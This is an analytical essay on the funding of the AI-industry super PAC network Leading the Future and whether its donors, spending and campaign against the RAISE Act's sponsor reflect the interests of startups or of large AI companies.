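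Still, the distinction mattered little to OpenAI's staff, who treated their president's personal gift as a reflection on the company, and Brockman answered them as employees. A couple whose position depends on OpenAI gave one third of LTF's reported money, and pressure from within OpenAI stopped the next payment, with no involvement from startups in either case.

The withdrawal probably made little difference to LTF's spending in 2026. The network reported $34 million in cash in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by Sledge. Citation Needed counted $37.6 million in spending on races over the whole cycle, about half of what the network had received. LTF could have spent much more even without Brockman's second payment. The loss matters more for the next elections, when LTF will depend even more heavily on a16z's founders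 unless it finds new donors.

At the end of October, Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026), a repost of another outlet's article, described LTF as "hemorrhaging donors". It quotes an anonymous Democratic fundraiser from Silicon Valley saying of the group, "They’re trying to hide right now." The Brockmans and Conway had stepped back by then, but "hemorrhaging" suggests a larger donor base than the seven reported donors the network began with, counting the Brockmans separately. Andreessen and Horowitz had already paid everything they are known to have pledged, so their lack of gifts since February is weak evidence that they have lost interest.

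### What the filings cannot show

Build American AI's donors are the largest unknown. If the April total of more than $140 million still included the Brockmans' unpaid $25 million, then around $39 million, more than the Brockmans gave, was outside the super PACs, most of it probably in the nonprofit. Google, Meta or many startups could have given that money without outsiders being able to tell, so the finding that no Big Tech company funds LTF holds only for the super PACs. Build American AI must report its total fundraising to the tax authorities each year, which should eventually allow a check on the estimate but will not reveal who gave the money.

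The super PACs' spending is also hard to follow. On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC against American Mission and Think Big. Each had reported paying nearly all its money to a single company, formed shortly after the super PAC, for a wide range of goods and services. Campaign Legal Center argues that neither company appears to be a genuine arm's-length vendor, and that the super PACs broke the law by not reporting whom the companies paid.

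Birnbaum (2026) reports in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that the companies are registered in Delaware, have no public presence and received over 90% of the two committees' spending. The amount had passed $30 million by late October, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Sledge's analysis.

If the allegation is right, the public cannot see which consultants, advertising firms or other businesses ultimately earned money from the campaign, but it can still see which candidates the committees supported or opposed and how much they spent on each. The complaint does not challenge the donor lists, so the shares given above would not change even if the FEC upheld it in full.

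### The money behind Public First

The rival network, Public First, keeps most of its money in its nonprofit. Public First Action had raised at least $50 million by April 2026, according to Sludge (2026), including $20 million that Anthropic gave in February. Anthropic gave at most 40% of that total, and at least $30 million came from donors the group has not named. Anthropic seems to have promised another $20 million in July, according to a Reuters report that Sledge cites.

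Public First's three super PACs held about $2.8 million in total at the end of March, compared with LTF's $51 million, according to Axios. Their donors included a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe, who gave between $1,000 and $100,000 each. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given $1 million, Sledge reports. The network's spending grew later in the year, and in October it gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long advocated AI safety laws.

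Other safety groups also raised money as donations to LTF dried up. Hashim and Irwin report that Guardrails Alliance received $1.65 million in new gifts and spent $1.2 million against candidates whom LTF supported. They also list $4 million in spending by a new group, Tomorrow Together. Hashim and Irwin expect the safety groups to be willing to outspend LTF. Even so, a16z's two founders have given LTF more than Anthropic is known to have given or promised to Public First.

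## Whether the group's aims are those of startups

LTF's donors are few and rich, but they could still be paying for policies that startups want. One can check this by comparing what the donors own with the laws the network has fought and the causes it has advertised.

### What the backers own

A16z manages tens of billions of dollars and holds shares in many young companies. It has also invested in OpenAI, and Sledge describes LTF's funders as OpenAI's president and investors. A policy that makes OpenAI more valuable therefore benefits both of LTF's main funders. According to the Washington Times, a16z's McCune and OpenAI's Lehane held talks before LTF's launch.

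These holdings create a possible conflict of interest. Many startups pay OpenAI for access to its models and would like to pay less, and some sell products that compete with OpenAI's own. But many policies would help both OpenAI and its customers, so judging whether the group's aims are those of startups also requires looking at the policies it supports.

OpenAI was worth close to $1 trillion in September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center. Since a16z's written definition of Little Tech sets no limit on size, one could argue that OpenAI is still a young company challenging Google. But it is now about as large as the trillion-dollar company that McCune contrasts with startups, and Perault names it as one of their rivals, so as a16z's staff use the term, OpenAI is not Little Tech. (The web page for the podcast episode where they said this carries a16z's standard notice that it may hold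 investments in the companies discussed.)

### Which companies the RAISE Act covers

LTF's most expensive campaign was against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Citation Needed counts $8.2 million spent against him, nearly all of what the network's super PACs spent opposing candidates. The campaign against Bores is therefore the best evidence of what LTF opposes.

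Bores (2026) recalls learning on 16 November 2025 that LTF had made him its main target, and three weeks later that it had pledged at least $10 million. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports that Moffatt and Vlasto called the RAISE Act a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". The objections it quotes are about jobs, economic growth, national security and competition with China, not startups.

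When LTF chose Bores as a target, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was still in the form legislators had passed in June 2025. It placed duties only on a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one "frontier" model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, at a computing cost of over $100 million.

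The June text also counted cheaper models as frontier models if a developer had trained them on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, at a computing cost of more than $5 million. A startup whose only such model had cost $6 million would still have been far below the $100 million total, so the act would not have applied to it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test of $500 million a year, the same as in California's SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and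 Education (RAISE) Act*, also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The table below relies on Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) for SB 53.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Duties of smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | None |
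| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ calculations must publish basic facts about it and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ calculations must publish transparency reports and protect whistleblowers |

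None of these texts covers a five-person company building a product on someone else's model. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* concludes that the New York law captures the country's largest AI developers under either threshold, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes California's revenue test as aimed at the largest companies.

The June text could have covered one kind of startup, a young laboratory that had raised enough money to spend $100 million on training but had few customers. Such companies are rare, but they are the challengers Perault wants to see at the frontier. The June text would have been a real burden on them, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The revenue test removed most of that burden.

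The amended law reaches smaller developers in one respect, because the duty to report incidents now applies to "both big and small models", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Even a smaller developer must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to be covered. The required report for such a developer is short, covering matters like the release date, the languages supported and the intended uses. The clause on fines mentions only developers above the revenue line.

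CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that LTF eventually supported the amended law and had opposed Bores largely because he pushed for the stronger version. Yet the campaign against Bores continued until the primary on 23 June 2026, even though Hochul had signed the amendment almost three months earlier and the campaign could no longer protect any startup from the stronger version.

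LTF's spending looks more like an attempt to deter other legislators than an attempt to keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of the seat Bores sought. LTF could answer that it was worried about Bores in Congress because he had wanted a tougher state law and might help write a federal one, which is a reasonable concern for an opponent of regulation. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored the act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out, and Citation Needed's figures imply almost no spending against him.

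### How state laws could still hurt startups

Defenders of LTF can reply that a law may hurt startups without applying to them directly. The most common version concerns the patchwork of state rules. Perault argues that a developer in Washington state may have to comply with laws from California and New York, at a cost that can exceed the benefit to people in those states. A large company can spread its legal costs over more customers than a startup can.

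How much a patchwork of state laws burdens startups depends on the laws in it. A startup can quickly tell that RAISE and SB 53 do not cover it, because it knows whether it has trained a model with 10²⁶ calculations. Perault's example of Colorado is much stronger. The state passed a law requiring companies to decide whether they are using AI in a "high risk" way and, if so, to carry out impact assessments. The size of the model doesn't matter, so a startup with no lawyer could have to do this. Perault would rather the state punish anyone who uses AI to break its discrimination law.

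Preempting laws like Colorado's could therefore save startups a good deal of money, but preempting RAISE would save most of them almost nothing. Morrison Foerster expects that aligning New York's law with California's will ease compliance across states for "large frontier developers", which have most of the compliance work to do. The New York law also lets the state's regulator accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, so a developer might not have to meet two standards.

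A federal law could be easier or harder on startups than the state laws it replaced, and support for preemption in general does little to show which LTF would accept. Vlasto told CNBC that LTF wants a broad national framework, and denied that the group was against state laws, citing its support for the final RAISE Act. McCune says a16z does not want to preempt all state law, only to have one federal framework for AI models and, "hopefully", for how people use them. In Congress, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, calls overriding state laws the foundation of any bill, while Ted Lieu, a Democrat who works on AI policy, says members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing".

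Thresholds can also change, as the RAISE Act's did within a year of its passage, though that change favoured startups with little revenue. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. The June text would have excluded runs that cost less than $100 million, unless they involved distillation, but the amended version has no such exclusion, so the law's lighter duties will probably reach more small developers over time.

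Startups that do well may also pass $500 million in revenue, and a smaller frontier developer could come under the law's main duties if a large company bought it, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates. An investment from a venture firm would not have that effect unless it gave the firm control. Investors have a separate reason to dislike the amended law, because it requires privately held developers above the revenue threshold to name everyone who owns 5% or more of them.

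The last part of the reply is that regulation also hurts startups that build on large models if it delays those models or makes them more expensive. The June text prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that killed or seriously injured a hundred people. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot control how others modify it, so this rule might have discouraged the release of open models, which many startups use. The amended law does not contain this prohibition.

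The law also seems not to cover startups that make modest changes to someone else's open model. Although it counts the computing power used for a model's original training as well as for later changes, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the full 10²⁶ calculations.

These replies show that startups have some reason to worry about state AI laws, but they do little to explain why LTF spent more opposing Bores than on any other race, when laws like Colorado's create more work for small companies.

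### Issues that divide startups from large AI companies

If LTF represented startups in particular, this would be easiest to see on issues where startups and large companies disagree. Perault says that in the early debate large companies pushed for a licensing system for advanced AI, which worried small ones. The two then moved closer, notably on preemption, which many large companies also support. Perault expected them to split again and said a16z would support or oppose others according to its own agenda, whatever their size, but LTF has made no comparable promise.

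The platform in LTF's launch release, as Georgia CEO reproduces it, is very general. LTF promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China gain superiority in AI or make it harder to bring people the benefits of AI. The platform does not mention antitrust, access to computing power or open models.

A startup may want the government to use antitrust law to stop a large company from favouring its own AI products in its search engine or cloud service. OpenAI might well agree if the large company were Google, so large and small companies are not always on opposite sides. And founders who hope to sell their company have reason to share a16z's objection to blocked acquisitions. A group that wanted to defend startups would still need a position on antitrust.

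Perault supports a public resource, run by the federal government or the states, that would reduce what startups pay for computing power and data. Politicians in both parties have backed the idea. The resource would help small developers much more than OpenAI, which can already raise the money it needs.

Open models may divide LTF's own donors, because a startup that can download a good model for free has less need to pay OpenAI. McCune objects to state proposals to ban open models and to export controls that might unintentionally cover American ones. Here a16z is defending something that startups use and that could draw customers away from OpenAI, but the firm is speaking for itself, and the argument is not in LTF's platform.

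The network's advertising has focused on issues other than startups. Build American AI first campaigned for federal rather than state rules. In May 2026, Wired reported that Build American AI was paying influencers $5,000 per video to present Chinese AI as a threat to national security. Worries about China can support almost any policy that speeds up American AI, whether it benefits large or small companies.

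The network has since turned to data centres. Curi (2026) reports in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash at the end of August and planned to spend millions of dollars on the issue, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The nonprofit was also launching the super PAC Building the Future, so it may be another source of that group's money.

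Build American AI presents Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states. It also praises the approach of the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, who wants data centre companies to pay for their own infrastructure. This position is more moderate than calling for as much building as possible, and it addresses voters' fears of higher electricity bills.

Startups have an interest in data centres because more supply should eventually make computing power cheaper to rent. But most startups rent only a small amount, and they gain only if the owners pass on lower costs. Companies that own data centres or need whole buildings full of chips, such as OpenAI, gain directly. The campaign is compatible with what startups want, but a group representing only large AI companies would have run it too.

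LTF's choice of issues probably results from who funds it. LTF depends on both a16z's founders and OpenAI's president, so it has good reason to campaign on issues they agree about, such as federal rules and more data centres, and to avoid issues that could divide them, such as open models.

### What startups themselves have asked for

Support from startups would strengthen LTF's case even if its donors had other motives. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California's law as a step "toward reducing patchwork policy". This supports the claim that companies want consistent rules. But the group's statement does not distinguish startups from large companies, and the group praised Hochul for a compromise between states, whereas a federal law would create consistency by overriding state laws.

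The NVCA and a16z argue for preemption on behalf of startups, but they speak as investors, and a16z often has to judge for itself what its portfolio companies would want.

Founders probably don't have a single view. A company training its own large model has more to fear from a law like RAISE than one selling an app built on OpenAI's model, and a company that gives its models away has different worries from both. All of them might tell a pollster that they dislike a patchwork of state laws. To learn whether LTF represents them, the pollster would also have to ask whether they would rather exempt small developers or override state laws altogether, and whether cheaper computing power or open models matter more to them than either.
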